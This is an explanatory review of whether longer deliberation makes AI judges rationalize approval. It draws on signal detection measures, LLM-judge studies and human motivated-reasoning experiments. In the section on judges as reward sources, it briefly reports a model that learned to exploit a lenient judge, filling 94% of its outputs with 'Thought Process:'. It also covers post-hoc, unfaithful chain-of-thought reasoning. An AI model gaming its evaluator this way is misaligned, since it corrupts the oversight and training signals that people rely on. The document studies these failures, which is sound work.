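# Does longer deliberation make AI evaluators rationalize approval rather than find faults?

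## The question and how a judge's errors are counted

An AI judge, also called an evaluator or a verifier, is a language model asked to rule on the quality or correctness of an answer. The answer under review, called the candidate answer, usually comes from another language model and sometimes from the same one. Judges are popular because human checking is slow. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) needed an estimated 200 person-hours to label the feedback that five models had written on 366 faulty school programs. A judge can label the same amount for the price of the computation.

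Many judges write out their reasoning before they give a verdict, and whoever runs them can control how long they reason. A judge that reasons longer may check more carefully, as people usually expect, or it may use the extra reasoning to argue for a verdict it already favoured after a first reading, without testing that verdict. The second pattern is rationalization. It resembles what psychologists call motivated reasoning, in which people argue towards a conclusion they want, though a language model could show the pattern without wanting anything. Since many judges favour approval from the outset, a judge that rationalizes would approve more wrong answers the longer it reasoned.

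### Where judges work

The effect of a wrong approval depends on how the verdict is used. On a benchmark, a model's score is the share of its answers that the judge accepts. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) considers a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. This judge overstates the score of any model whose true accuracy is below 75% and understates it above 75%. For example, a model that is right 20% of the time would score 42%.

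Judges also supply rewards in reinforcement learning. A model produces many answers, a checker scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring kind more frequent. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of faulty checkers in this role. Random mistakes mostly slowed training. Wrong approvals did far more damage when the model could learn to trigger them. In one case, 94.26% of the model's outputs became just the phrase "Thought Process:" because the judge was prone to approving openers of that sort.

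Developers also use judges to filter candidate answers. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had models produce 64 answers to each problem and kept those that a judge called correct. A false rejection does little harm in this setup as long as other correct answers remain, but every wrong answer the judge accepts stays in the pool.

Finally, judges check agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps with tools such as a code editor. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) gave judges a reported software fault and an agent's repair, asked whether the repair resolved the fault, and compared the verdicts with test results. In eight cases, the verdicts alone suggested that a new agent version was an upgrade, but the test results could not establish that it was.

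### What more deliberation can mean

"Longer deliberation" most commonly means longer reasoning. Reasoning effort is the amount of text a model may or must generate before its verdict. Developers control it with an on-off switch, a length limit or an instruction.

One can also run the same judge several times and take the majority verdict. This doesn't give any single run more room to find a fault, and its benefit is limited because a judge tends to repeat its own mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated the correlation between votes in panels made up of a single model. It was 0.944 to 0.972 for Qwen3 models and 0.664 to 0.706 for MiniMax models, where 1 would mean that every further vote copies the first.

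A judge with tools can run the candidate's code or look up a claim. This gives it information it could not get by reasoning alone, so an improvement from tools is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning.

The judge's own deliberation is distinct from reasoning that arrives with the candidate answer. In Zhou and colleagues' set-up, a candidate consists of a worked solution and a final answer, and the judge reads both before writing any reasoning of its own. If someone lengthens the worked solution and approvals go up, the judge has read a more persuasive text but has not necessarily deliberated longer. Their case studies suggest that this can happen when strong models carry an early error through the rest of a solution without contradicting themselves, and judges accept the coherent result. Extra text from the candidate does not always make approval more likely, though. Li randomly varied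 whether judges saw the coding agent's closing message and found no rise in false acceptances when they did.

### Two errors and two measures

A judge that must answer yes or no can err by approving a wrong answer (a false acceptance) or rejecting a correct one (a false rejection). Let H be the share of correct answers the judge accepts, and F the share of wrong answers it accepts. The false acceptance rate is then F, and the false rejection rate is 1 − H. Balanced accuracy is the average of H and 1 − F, which is the accuracy the judge would have on a set with as many correct answers as wrong ones.

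Two further measures come from signal detection theory. In its picture each answer produces some amount of evidence in its own favour, more on average if the answer is correct, and the judge accepts whenever the amount exceeds a cut-off. The measures are

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z takes a share and gives the point on the standard bell curve below which that share of the area lies, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The same change in share affects z more near 0 or 1 than near 0.50. Going from 0.95 to 0.99 adds about 0.68 to z, while going from 0.50 to 0.54 adds 0.10.

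The first measure, d′, is discrimination, or how well the judge separates correct answers from wrong ones, regardless of how readily it approves answers in general. The second, c, is the threshold, which measures that readiness. A judge with c at zero approves wrong answers at the same rate as it rejects correct ones, and a judge with a negative c leans towards approval.

An example shows why both are necessary. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, then accepts 95% and 55% after someone raises its reasoning effort.

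| | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| H (correct answers accepted) | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| F (wrong answers accepted) | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| d′ | 1.10 | 1.52 |
| c | −0.29 | −0.89 |

Balanced accuracy does not change, because the judge gains 15 points on correct answers and loses 15 on wrong ones, so this figure does not show that effort changed the judge's behaviour. Out of 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, the judge used to approve 120 and now approves 150, and c has moved a long way towards approval.

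At the same time, d′ has gone up. If only the cut-off had shifted, a judge that accepted 95% of correct answers would have accepted about 71% of wrong ones, but this judge accepted 55%. It accepts more wrong answers than before, yet on this measure it is better at telling right from wrong. That improvement is debatable, because the plain difference H − F, which some researchers prefer as a measure of discrimination, is 0.40 in both columns, and d′ rises only because z stretches the scale near 1. But neither measure shows the judge getting worse at telling the answers apart, although the rise in false acceptances might suggest it had.

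Whether such a change helps depends on how many of the answers are correct. The judge's ordinary accuracy rises from 78% to 90% if 90% of the answers are correct, but falls from 62% to 50% if only 10% are.

Real models can also reach similar accuracy with opposite tendencies. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied how models decide whether to use a tool. Two of their models had balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64, but the first rarely called the tool even when it should have, while the second called it on most examples.

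In *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026) asked three models to check worked maths solutions, a task closer to judging. In some cases the model had first audited and repaired a different solution. This earlier exchange moved the threshold, c, towards approval in all 15 combinations of model and wording, and 13 of those shifts survived statistical correction. No change in d′ survived it, although the design could detect only larger changes in d′ than in c. With the main wording, false alarms about correct solutions fell by 2.8 to 6.5 percentage points, while the models caught 0.3 to 1.6 points fewer of the wrong ones. Balanced accuracy therefore improved, and a shift towards approval is desirable when a judge starts out too strict.

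The formulas assume that the evidence for correct answers and for wrong ones has the same spread, and they describe a pattern of verdicts without explaining how a model arrives at them, as *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) points out. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested whether d′ stays the same under changes that should affect only the readiness to say yes. It mostly did, but it still moved by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction. A difference of about 0.1 in d′ between two effort settings is therefore weak evidence of better or worse discrimination.

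F also depends on which model wrote the answers. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B as judge rejected 68% of the wrong maths solutions from a weak model and 17% of those from a strong one. A fair comparison of two effort settings therefore has to use the same candidate answers for both.

### The lean towards approval

Many judges lean towards approval before anyone changes their reasoning effort. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* reports that models accept correct solutions more reliably than they reject incorrect ones. Jain and colleagues report the most lopsided figures. Most of their 14 judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback on school programs but typically rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A judge with exactly those two rates has a d′ of about 1.08 and a c of about −1.21. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so this judge would be right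 about 91% of the time, while a judge that approved everything without reading it would be right 92.5% of the time.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about high accuracy figures and reports a considerable lean in a much newer model, GPT-5.5, on exam questions with images. The table compares this result with others; Li's figures are medians.

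| Judge | Material | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Software repairs | 66.0% | 13.1% | Li |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Software repairs | 65.7% | 9.6% | Li |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Feedback on programs | 46.5% | 16.2% | Jain and colleagues |
| GPT-5.5 | Questions with images | 40.2% | 15.6% | Choi and colleagues |
| GPT-6 Sol | Software repairs | 40.0% | 22.2% | Li |
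| A language-model verifier | Maths problems (MATH-500) | 33.6% | 16.2% | Gupta and Joshi |
| Ministral-3-14B | Worked maths solutions | 3.1% | 69.1% | Mazaheri and Mazaheri |
| AceMath-7B-RM | Answers with artificial errors | 2.0% | 39.2% | Gupta and Joshi |

Ministral-3-14B and the verifier on MATH-500 have almost equal d′, at about 1.37 and 1.41, while their c values are about +1.18 and −0.28. They judged different material, so the match in d′ is partly luck, but the pair illustrates how two judges with similar discernment can make nearly opposite mistakes.

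Other studies report how a judge's errors divide between false acceptances and false rejections. In *SLMJury* (2026), roughly 60 to 65% of the errors of the three best small judges were false acceptances. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) compared GPT-5.5 with a strict automatic checker on 997 maths responses. The judge accepted 127 responses that the checker rejected, and rejected one that the checker accepted. These counts exaggerate the judge's lean towards acceptance, because most of the responses were wrong and so gave it more chances to make false acceptances. But if the checker is taken as correct, the judge still accepted 15.3% of the wrong responses and rejected only 0.6% of the correct ones. On medical questions about images, *Verification Mirage* (2026) found that the odds of a mistaken verdict were 56 times higher when the candidate answer was wrong, though the models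 in that study were checking their own answers.

Language models that read an answer and rule on it commonly lean towards approval, but there are too many exceptions to dismiss as noise, so the lean has to be measured for each judge. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), the stricter Claude and Gemini judges made more than three false rejections for every false acceptance, while GPT-5.4 made nearly equal numbers of each. In *VerifierBench* (2026), 19 models wrote programs to check an agent's work, and every model's programs erred towards rejection, accepting between 21.1% and 70.2% of valid solutions. Checkers that compare an answer with a key by fixed rules also err mostly towards rejection. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of error depends on what a checker tests and who built it.

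### Three hypotheses about longer reasoning

A judge's first leaning is the verdict it would give if it had to answer immediately. Longer reasoning might have any of three effects, which lead to different predictions. The judge might build a case for approval regardless of its first leaning, find faults that a quick reading misses, or strengthen its first leaning, whether that was to approve or reject.

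| Longer reasoning… | H | F | Where the first leaning was to reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| builds a case for approval | Rises | Rises | Some rejections become approvals, for wrong answers too |
| finds more faults | Holds steady, or falls if the judge also finds imaginary faults | Falls | Rejections of wrong answers stand |
| strengthens the first leaning | Rises if most correct answers look right at first | Rises or falls with how the wrong answers look at first | Rejections harden, including mistaken ones |

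Fault-finding covers two different outcomes. If a judge finds real errors, F falls and H stays the same, so d′ rises. If it only becomes stricter, both F and H fall, and the change shows up in c.

The strengthening hypothesis is the hardest to test using H and F. Suppose a judge accepts 40% of wrong answers at low effort. If it accepts each one with a probability of 0.40, strengthening would push nearly every verdict to rejection, and F would fall towards zero. If it always accepts the same 40% and always rejects the rest, strengthening would change no verdicts, and F would stay the same. An experimenter has to run the judge several times on each answer at low effort to tell these cases apart.

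A judge that builds a case for approval and a judge that defends its first leaning behave alike when that leaning was to approve. Most false acceptances by a lenient judge are probably of this sort, so an experiment that reports only how many wrong answers passed cannot separate the two accounts. An experiment can separate them by tracking the answers that the judge at first rejected. If longer reasoning turns many of those rejections into approvals, including approvals of wrong answers, the judge favours approval itself. If the rejections stick even when the answer was correct, the judge is defending its first leaning. Some verdicts will flip from one run to the next at any effort setting, so flips between low and high effort count only to the extent that they exceed those between two runs at the same effort.

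## Why more computation can leave a judge's first leaning in place

Extra computation can remove the random part of a judge's error. A mistake the judge makes most of the time is harder to remove, and repeating the judgment can make it permanent. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues, 2026) shows why with a short piece of algebra.

### Repeated judgments

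Suppose a judge scores a correct answer and a wrong answer to the same problem, and with probability p the wrong one scores at least as high. Let Z be 1 when this happens and 0 when it does not. The average of Z is p, which is also the expected error, since a perfect judge would always produce 0. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average. Z is only ever 0 or 1, so its square equals Z, and its variance is p − p², or p(1 − p). It follows that

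p = p² + p(1 − p)

The squared bias, p², measures how far the judge's average behaviour is from the right ordering. The variance, p(1 − p), measures how much the ordering changes from one run to the next. Variance is zero both for a judge that always gets the pair right and for one that always gets it wrong.

The table shows the results of taking the majority verdict after the judge compares a pair many times, assuming that the runs are independent. It covers one pair that the judge gets wrong 60% of the time and one that it gets wrong 40% of the time.

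| Votes | p = 0.6: error | Squared bias | Variance | p = 0.4: error | Squared bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.360 | 0.240 | 0.400 | 0.160 | 0.240 |
| 21 | 0.826 | 0.682 | 0.144 | 0.174 | 0.030 | 0.144 |
| 101 | 0.979 | 0.958 | 0.021 | 0.021 | 0.000 | 0.021 |

Majority voting settles on the wrong verdict for a pair where each vote has a 0.6 chance of being wrong, and on the right verdict where that chance is 0.4. Variance falls equally in both cases. In a set with nine pairs at 0.4 and one at 0.6, the average squared bias would fall from 0.18 to about 0.10 after 21 votes and then stay there, because voting corrects the nine pairs but makes the wrong verdict on the tenth permanent.

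Buvanesh and colleagues found this pattern in two models, Qwen3.5-4B and GPT-OSS-20B, on competition maths, programming problems and puzzles. Each model wrote 128 solutions per problem and then scored them. In the main method, the model scored random groups of four solutions side by side, and the experimenters averaged each solution's scores over up to 20 rounds. They repeated the whole procedure 20 times to estimate p for every pair of a correct and a wrong solution. Variance kept falling as they added rounds, but squared bias fell at first and then levelled off. Between 10 and 20 rounds, squared bias changed by at most 8%, while variance fell by 19 to 28%.

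At 20 rounds, bias made up 66 to 87% of the ranking error. Buvanesh and colleagues extended the variance curve to unlimited rounds and estimated that bias would eventually make up 91 to 99%. Averaging removes variance, so bias will make up most of the remaining error even for a very good judge. The size of that error matters more, and here it was considerable. On average, the models chose a correct solution 14.3 percentage points less often than one was available among the 128. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much more capable model, still fell about 9 points short when it chose among eight attempts at command-line tasks.

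The remaining error also depends on the judge and on whether it sees a solution alone or alongside others. When GPT-OSS-20B replaced Qwen3.5-4B as the judge of Qwen's maths solutions, the ranking error after 20 rounds fell from 0.17 to 0.07. In another case, a wrong solution assumed that three unknowns were greater than 1, although the problem only required them to be positive. GPT-OSS-20B rated this solution 10 on 19 of 20 attempts when it saw it alone, so more attempts of that kind would have left the mistake in place. When it saw the same solution in a group of four, it rated it 1 or 2 on 17 of 20 attempts. In one of those groups, another solution had reached 1/576 instead of 576, and the judge then examined the assumption.

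This result does not directly concern approval. The judge only picks the better answer, so there is no threshold, c, that could move towards approval. The algebra also applies to a yes-or-no judge if p is the chance of a wrong verdict on one answer, but it still describes repeated judgments rather than longer deliberation. GPT-OSS-20B reasoned at medium effort throughout the experiment.

### From many votes to one chain of reasoning

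Each vote starts afresh from the question, but each step in a chain of reasoning starts from everything the model has already written, so an early remark in an answer's favour can affect every later step. Whether a long chain will remove a wrong first leaning depends on how often a step reverses it.

How much extra reasoning helps a judge that starts out wrong depends on how often a step corrects its leaning. In a simple model, each step has a chance a of correcting a wrong leaning and a chance b of turning a right one wrong. If both stay constant, the share of reasoning chains with a wrong leaning approaches b/(a + b), whatever their first leaning. With a = 0.10 and b = 0.02, a chain that began wrong has a 40% chance of being wrong after ten steps and an 18% chance after thirty. Rationalization would make corrections rarer. If it lowered a to 0.01 and left b the same, the figures would be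 91% and 80%.

Experiments confirm that longer reasoning and repeated answers affect error differently. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) also splits errors into bias and variance. When OpenAI's o4-mini answered graduate-level science questions many times, averaging the probabilities from several answers reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers and left bias unchanged. But among several models' answers to the same question, variance made up more of the error when the reasoning was longer, while accuracy was similar. Length may not have caused the inconsistency, since a model may write more when it is already struggling with the question. When the researchers raised the reasoning budget themselves, accuracy improved, and variance's share of the error fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4.

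He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, looked for entrenchment within single chains. Their test rests on a rule of rational belief: anyone who expects to be more confident tomorrow should already be more confident today, so the current belief should not predict the direction of the next change. They had another model read each step of a chain and rate, from 0 to 1, how strongly it favoured a conclusion. Then they fitted the equation

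change in belief = β₀ + β₁ × current belief

A positive β₁ means that the gap between beliefs that start high and beliefs that start low tends to widen. It was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, instruction and subject. In one subject, which was close to judging, the model read a paper's abstract and reviews and decided whether a conference should accept it. β₁ averaged 0.086 per step there, so if two papers started with beliefs of 0.8 and 0.3, the gap between them would widen by about 0.04 in the first step. Across all subjects, telling the models to think critically barely lowered the average β₁, from 0.075 to 0.072.

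This slope applies to low beliefs as much as high ones, so it gives no reason to expect approval over rejection. A general drift towards acceptance would appear in the intercept, β₀, which the score leaves out. The ratings are also based on the wording of the chain, so a chain that begins tentatively and ends firmly could produce a positive slope without any bias. Higher scores were associated with less accurate forecasts of real events, which suggests that the score reflects more than writing style, but He and colleagues could not establish the same link for paper reviews.

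### How the strength of a first belief shapes the reasoning

In *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wan, Jia and Li (2025) examined which first beliefs survive reasoning. They recorded the probabilities that three small models gave to the options of a multiple-choice question before any reasoning, and counted a belief as strong if nearly all the probability fell on one option. They looked most closely at Mistral-7B on common-sense questions. When its belief was strong, the model tended to write shorter chains, explain the favoured option more and give fewer reasons against the others. It also kept its first answer more often, even when it was confidently wrong.

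A model that is sure for good reason also needs few words, so the pattern could arise without bias. Wan and colleagues therefore had models read another model's reasoning for an option other than their own first choice. Models with strong beliefs switched to that option in 38 to 51% of cases, and models with weak beliefs did so in 57 to 83%. Some of this resistance may have been justified, because the experiment measured whether models followed the reasoning, regardless of whether it was correct.

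If judges behave the same way, a judge that starts out confident that an answer is correct or incorrect will briefly explain why and write little about the opposite case. Longer reasoning should then change verdicts mainly when the first leaning is weak. This prediction is extrapolated from models with 7 to 8 billion parameters that reasoned in a single pass, without the backtracking common in newer reasoning models.

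### Testing whether the decision came first

Reasoning is post hoc if the model's answer was fixed before it wrote the reasoning. Lanham, Chen and colleagues tested for this in two ways in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They cut chains of reasoning short and made the model answer immediately. If it gave the same answer as after the full chain, the missing steps had made no difference. They also inserted a mistake into a chain and let the model continue, to see whether the answer changed. In the first test, reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school-level science questions and more than 60% of the time on algebra problems.

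Later studies tried to find when a model settles on its answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) made DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B answer before they had finished reasoning. They also trained probes, small classifiers that predict the final answer from a model's internal activity. On questions that mainly require recall, both methods predicted the final answer with high accuracy almost from the start. On graduate-level science questions, the answer emerged more gradually.

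Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that a single sentence often takes a model from no clear answer to its final one. This sentence typically came 43 to 68% of the way through the reasoning chain in GPT-OSS-20B and 13 to 23% of the way through in a Gemma 4 model. Before it, the models sometimes took up other answers and dropped them. The text after it often looked like rechecking but had little effect on the answer. When Scalena and colleagues altered 20% of the numbers after the decisive sentence in GPT-OSS-20B's chains, the answer stayed the same in 95% of runs, compared with 61% when they altered numbers up to and including that sentence. They excluded problems that the model could already solve without reasoning, so these figures probably understate how often a model has settled on its answer before the chain begins.

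In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) deliberately produced rationalization. In five small models, probes could usually predict the final answer before any reasoning, though less well on logical deduction. The researchers then pushed the models' internal activity towards the wrong answer as they reasoned. The models often changed their answers, and some invented premises to match, such as the claim that the footballer Lionel Messi is a basketball player. A model trained for reasoning seldom changed its answer under the same treatment. Because the push lasted for the whole chain, the experiment does not show the effect of a wrong leaning present only at the start.

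Post-hoc reasoning alone cannot make a judge more lenient as effort rises, because the judge settles its verdict before writing, and writing more doesn't change it.

### How reasoning can overturn a first leaning

There is also a good argument that longer reasoning should correct first impressions. A model does a limited amount of computation for each token it produces, but it can write down intermediate results and build on them, which lets it do calculations too long for an immediate answer. It can also bring up a relevant fact that the immediate answer did not use. A judge that adds up a column of figures may find that the candidate's plausible-looking total is wrong.

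The content of the reasoning steps appears to matter. Lanham and colleagues replaced the reasoning with rows of dots and found no gain in accuracy. Cox and colleagues found that written reasoning raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on logical deduction from 65.4% to 89.6%. On judging whether social behaviour is acceptable, which involves little calculation, its accuracy went from 89.8% to 88.6%.

Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, measured how often further reasoning gains or loses a correct answer when small models solve maths problems. At 379 points where a 1.5-billion-parameter model held a correct answer, further reasoning lost it 3.6% of the time on average. Reasoning chains still running between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens (pieces of words) gained 8.5 percentage points of accuracy in that model and 20.0 in a 7-billion-parameter one. Some of this gain probably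 came from finishing incomplete calculations rather than overturning a conclusion.

They also interrupted chains that had reached the correct answer by inserting a sentence that claimed there was an error and gave a wrong answer. The model was correct in 32.2% of cases when it had to answer immediately, but in 93.6% when it could continue reasoning, almost the same as without the interruption. So a wrong statement does not always determine the steps after it. But the model had already reached the correct answer and may have returned to it, so the test is weak evidence that a model can abandon a wrong leaning of its own. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) reports that a wrong first step is usually followed by a wrong final answer, although hard problems would tend to produce both.

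### Which verdict entrenchment favours

Longer reasoning that entrenches a judge's first leaning can raise or lower the false acceptance rate, F, depending on how many wrong answers are plausible. Suppose a judge that answers at once accepts plausible wrong answers 70% of the time and obvious ones 20% of the time. If 60% of the wrong answers are plausible, F is 0.50. If longer reasoning made the judge always give the verdict it already leaned toward, it would accept every plausible wrong answer and reject every obvious one, so F would rise to 0.60. If only 20% of the wrong answers were plausible, the same change would lower F from 0.30 to 0.20.

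A persuasive worked solution may make a judge lean towards approval at first, but the judge reads it at every effort setting. Longer reasoning may even lead to more rejections, because one fault is enough to reject an answer and each further check is another chance to find one, real or imagined. A judge that wrongly objects in 1% of its checks, independently each time, would reject about 10% of correct solutions after ten checks and 39% after fifty. Theory therefore gives no special reason to expect more approval from longer reasoning unless the judge initially leans towards approval, as many do.

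## Experiments on people: does thinking longer entrench a judgment or correct it?

Psychologists have long tested whether people use extra thought to check a judgment or to defend it. Much of this work builds on Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), a review of how wishes affect reasoning. Kunda distinguishes the wish to be accurate from the wish to reach a particular conclusion, which she calls a directional goal.

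### Wanted conclusions need a justification

In Kunda's account, people with a directional goal, meaning a conclusion they want to reach, try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer. They accept the conclusion only if they find enough support for it, but their search for support is biased. Someone who wants to believe they will do well at university may remember past successes more readily than failures, and may theorize that their personality suits academic work. The process feels objective because they don't notice that a different wish would have brought different memories to mind. When the arguments against a wanted conclusion are strong, people often give it up.

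This leaves open whether more thinking reduces the bias or increases it. People who think longer may find more support for the conclusion they want, but they may also find a fact that makes it impossible to defend. Bias should do the most harm when the evidence is hard to interpret. Consistent with this, Lindholm, Isohanni and Svenson (2023) reported in a conference poster, *Motivated Numeracy*, that participants interpreted politically charged numbers in line with their ideology, but that this bias dropped significantly when the researchers simplified the problem.

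Kunda also reviewed experiments that gave people a reason to be accurate, for example by telling them they would have to justify their judgments to others. These participants relied less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes, and starting numbers had less influence on their estimates. Time pressure made the same biases worse. Both results suggest that haste causes many errors of judgment and that more careful thought can prevent them.

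In experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, having to justify their judgments helped people only if they knew about it before they read the evidence. Telling them after they had read it, but before they gave their judgment, made no difference. The benefit seems to have come from reading the evidence more carefully, so an AI judge that skims an answer and then reasons about it at length may not get the same benefit.

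More elaborate thought made some judgments worse. When people expected to justify their predictions about a person, irrelevant details about that person influenced the predictions more. Kunda concluded that wanting to be accurate helps only if people know a better way of reasoning, recognise that it is better and can use it when they need it.

### Explaining a possibility makes it seem more likely

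People can become overconfident in a claim without wanting it to be true. *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (Koehler, 1991) reviewed experiments in which people became more confident that a possibility was true after being asked to explain or imagine it. Koehler argued that people who explain a hypothesis temporarily assume it is true and check how well it accounts for the evidence. This assumption affects how they see the problem, what information they look for and how they weigh it, which puts alternative hypotheses at a disadvantage. On this account, any task that makes people treat a hypothesis as true should have the same effect. In later work on explanations, Tešić and Hahn describe the rise in confidence as a consistent finding.

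People tend to be too confident even without such a task. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) cite experiments in which people were wrong about 20% of the time when they said they were absolutely certain of an answer. The participants were confident enough to bet money on these answers.

Koehler's account may apply to AI judges more directly than Kunda's, because it doesn't require the judge to want a particular conclusion. A judge that retraces a candidate's solution and works out why each step might be right is temporarily treating the solution as correct. The longer it does this, the more confident it might become in the solution, whatever it thought at first. That would move the threshold, c, towards approval. The effect on discrimination, d′, would depend on whether wrong answers are harder to explain than correct ones. If the judge gets stuck when it tries to justify a wrong step,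 trying to explain the solution helps it find errors.

Koehler's conclusion is about confidence, though, and greater confidence is an improvement when the hypothesis is true. His conclusion doesn't establish that explaining a claim makes people worse at telling true claims from false ones.

### Do better reasoners defend their side more effectively?

If people use reasoning to defend their side, those who reason best should be the most biased. *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017) reported the best-known evidence for this prediction. The researchers gave 1,111 US adults a test of numeracy, the ability to work with numbers, and then a table of results from a fictional study. The study was about a skin cream for some participants and a ban on carrying concealed handguns for others. The researchers also swapped the column headings for some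 participants, so that the same numbers supported opposite conclusions.

The task was difficult because the obvious reading of the table was wrong. *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* gives an example:

| | Crime increased | Crime decreased | Share with an increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Cities without gun control | 107 | 21 | 84% |

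In the data Kahan and colleagues showed participants, crime increased in a smaller share of the cities with gun control than of those without it. But there were more cities with gun control, so a hasty reader who compares only the number of cities where crime increased (223 with gun control, 107 without) concludes that gun control increases crime. Overall, 59% of participants chose the wrong answer.

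More numerate people did better on the skin cream problem regardless of their politics, but on the handgun ban problem they did better mainly when the correct answer suited their politics. The researchers estimated that among people with high numeracy scores, those whose politics fitted the correct answer were 45 percentage points more likely to find it than those whose politics fitted the wrong one. Among people with low scores, the gap was 25 points. The difference between the two gaps was 20 points, with a margin of error of 16.

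Kahan and colleagues' explanation is that numerate people stop at the obvious reading if it suits their politics, and otherwise work out the proportions and find the right answer. On this account, the mistakes come from too little reasoning, and people would make fewer if they had to work out the proportions every time. So even if the finding is right, it gives little reason to think that making a judge reason for longer would increase its bias. It gives more reason to worry about judges that decide for themselves when to stop.

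The finding has also replicated poorly. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, cite one independent team that replicated it, in Australia, as well as six failed attempts and three with mixed results. They count *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021) as mixed, but Strömbäck, Andersson and colleagues (2021), in *Motivated reasoning, fast and slow*, describe it as unsuccessful.

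Members of the original team had suggested that the failures might be due to small, unrepresentative samples. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore tested 2,355 Americans, about twice the original number, from a nationally representative panel that one of them had accepted as suitable. Across five political topics, people were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their politics. But numeracy helped them equally whether the answer suited them or not. On gun control, the original topic, this political bias was about 19 points among the less numerate and only 2 points among the more numerate. That difference was not statistically significant, but it was in the opposite direction to the original finding.

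*Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning in a Western European Sample* (Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, 2019) also found the bias but no extra polarization among highly numerate people. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans among 1,114 participants who interpreted tables about topics such as masks and vaccines. Political bias appears in some tasks and not in others, and the evidence that skilled reasoners have more of it is weak.

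*Susceptibility to poor arguments* is closer to a judge's task, because a judge usually evaluates an argument. Participants rated badly justified arguments on five contested topics, including nuclear power and euthanasia. In nine of ten sets of arguments, their attitudes predicted the ratings better than their cognitive abilities and thinking styles did. However, cognitive sophistication helped people reject bad arguments for views they held. A lenient judge needs the same skill to reject wrong answers that look right to it. The study compared different people, so it cannot establish that thinking longer would have helped any of them.

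### Experiments that limit deliberation

Besides thinking more, numerate people may also know more or have better first impressions than others. To isolate the effect of deliberation, an experimenter has to vary how much similar people can think.

Strömbäck and colleagues tested the effect of time pressure on 1,207 people in Sweden, who read tables about immigration and crime, and about gender quotas and company profits. Half had 45 seconds for each table and half had no limit. The typical response took 32 seconds under time pressure and 56 seconds without it. Time pressure made correct answers less likely, by about 18 percentage points for immigration and 7.5 for quotas.

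Ideology also affected the answers. The table on immigration showed that crime had fallen, and people who thought of themselves as Swedes first were 14 points less likely to read it correctly than those who thought of themselves as world citizens. Time pressure did not significantly change such gaps on either topic. They were somewhat smaller under pressure, which would be expected if deliberation increases bias, but hurried people probably also guess more often, and guessing alone would narrow the gaps. More time clearly made people more accurate.

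In *Reasoning about climate change* (2023), Bago, Rand and Pennycook separated political loyalty from what people already believed. They ran two studies in the United States, the first with 1,007 participants. Everyone rated six arguments about climate change, three for and three against the view that humans cause it. One group had to answer within 28 seconds while remembering a pattern of dots, which left little capacity for deliberation. The other group could think for as long as it liked. The researchers also asked about each person's party and beliefs about climate change.

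Deliberation brought people's ratings closer to their beliefs about the climate. It did not push Democrats and Republicans apart after accounting for those beliefs, as it should have if people deliberate to defend their party. The table shows how much deliberation changed agreement with arguments against human-caused climate change, in points on the rating scale.

| Group | First study | Second study |
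|---|---|---|
| People who accepted climate change | −8.1 | −8.5 |
| People who denied it | +13.2 | +10.1 |
| Republicans who accepted it | −6.2 | −5.9 |
| Republicans who denied it | +14.3 | +13.8 |

Republicans moved in opposite directions depending on what they believed, so party loyalty cannot explain the change. Deliberation had no significant effect on ratings of the arguments for climate change. Bago and colleagues think people were more familiar with these arguments and could immediately connect them with their beliefs. In a further study of 4,733 people, deliberation did more to align ratings with beliefs when an argument was less familiar.

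People who denied climate change agreed more with an unfamiliar argument on their own side when they had time to think than when they answered quickly. This looks like entrenchment of what they already believed about the subject, since deliberation moved them towards that belief and away from their first reaction to the argument. An AI judge's immediate verdict may likewise differ from the one its knowledge supports, and longer reasoning may replace the first with the second, which helps only if the knowledge is right.

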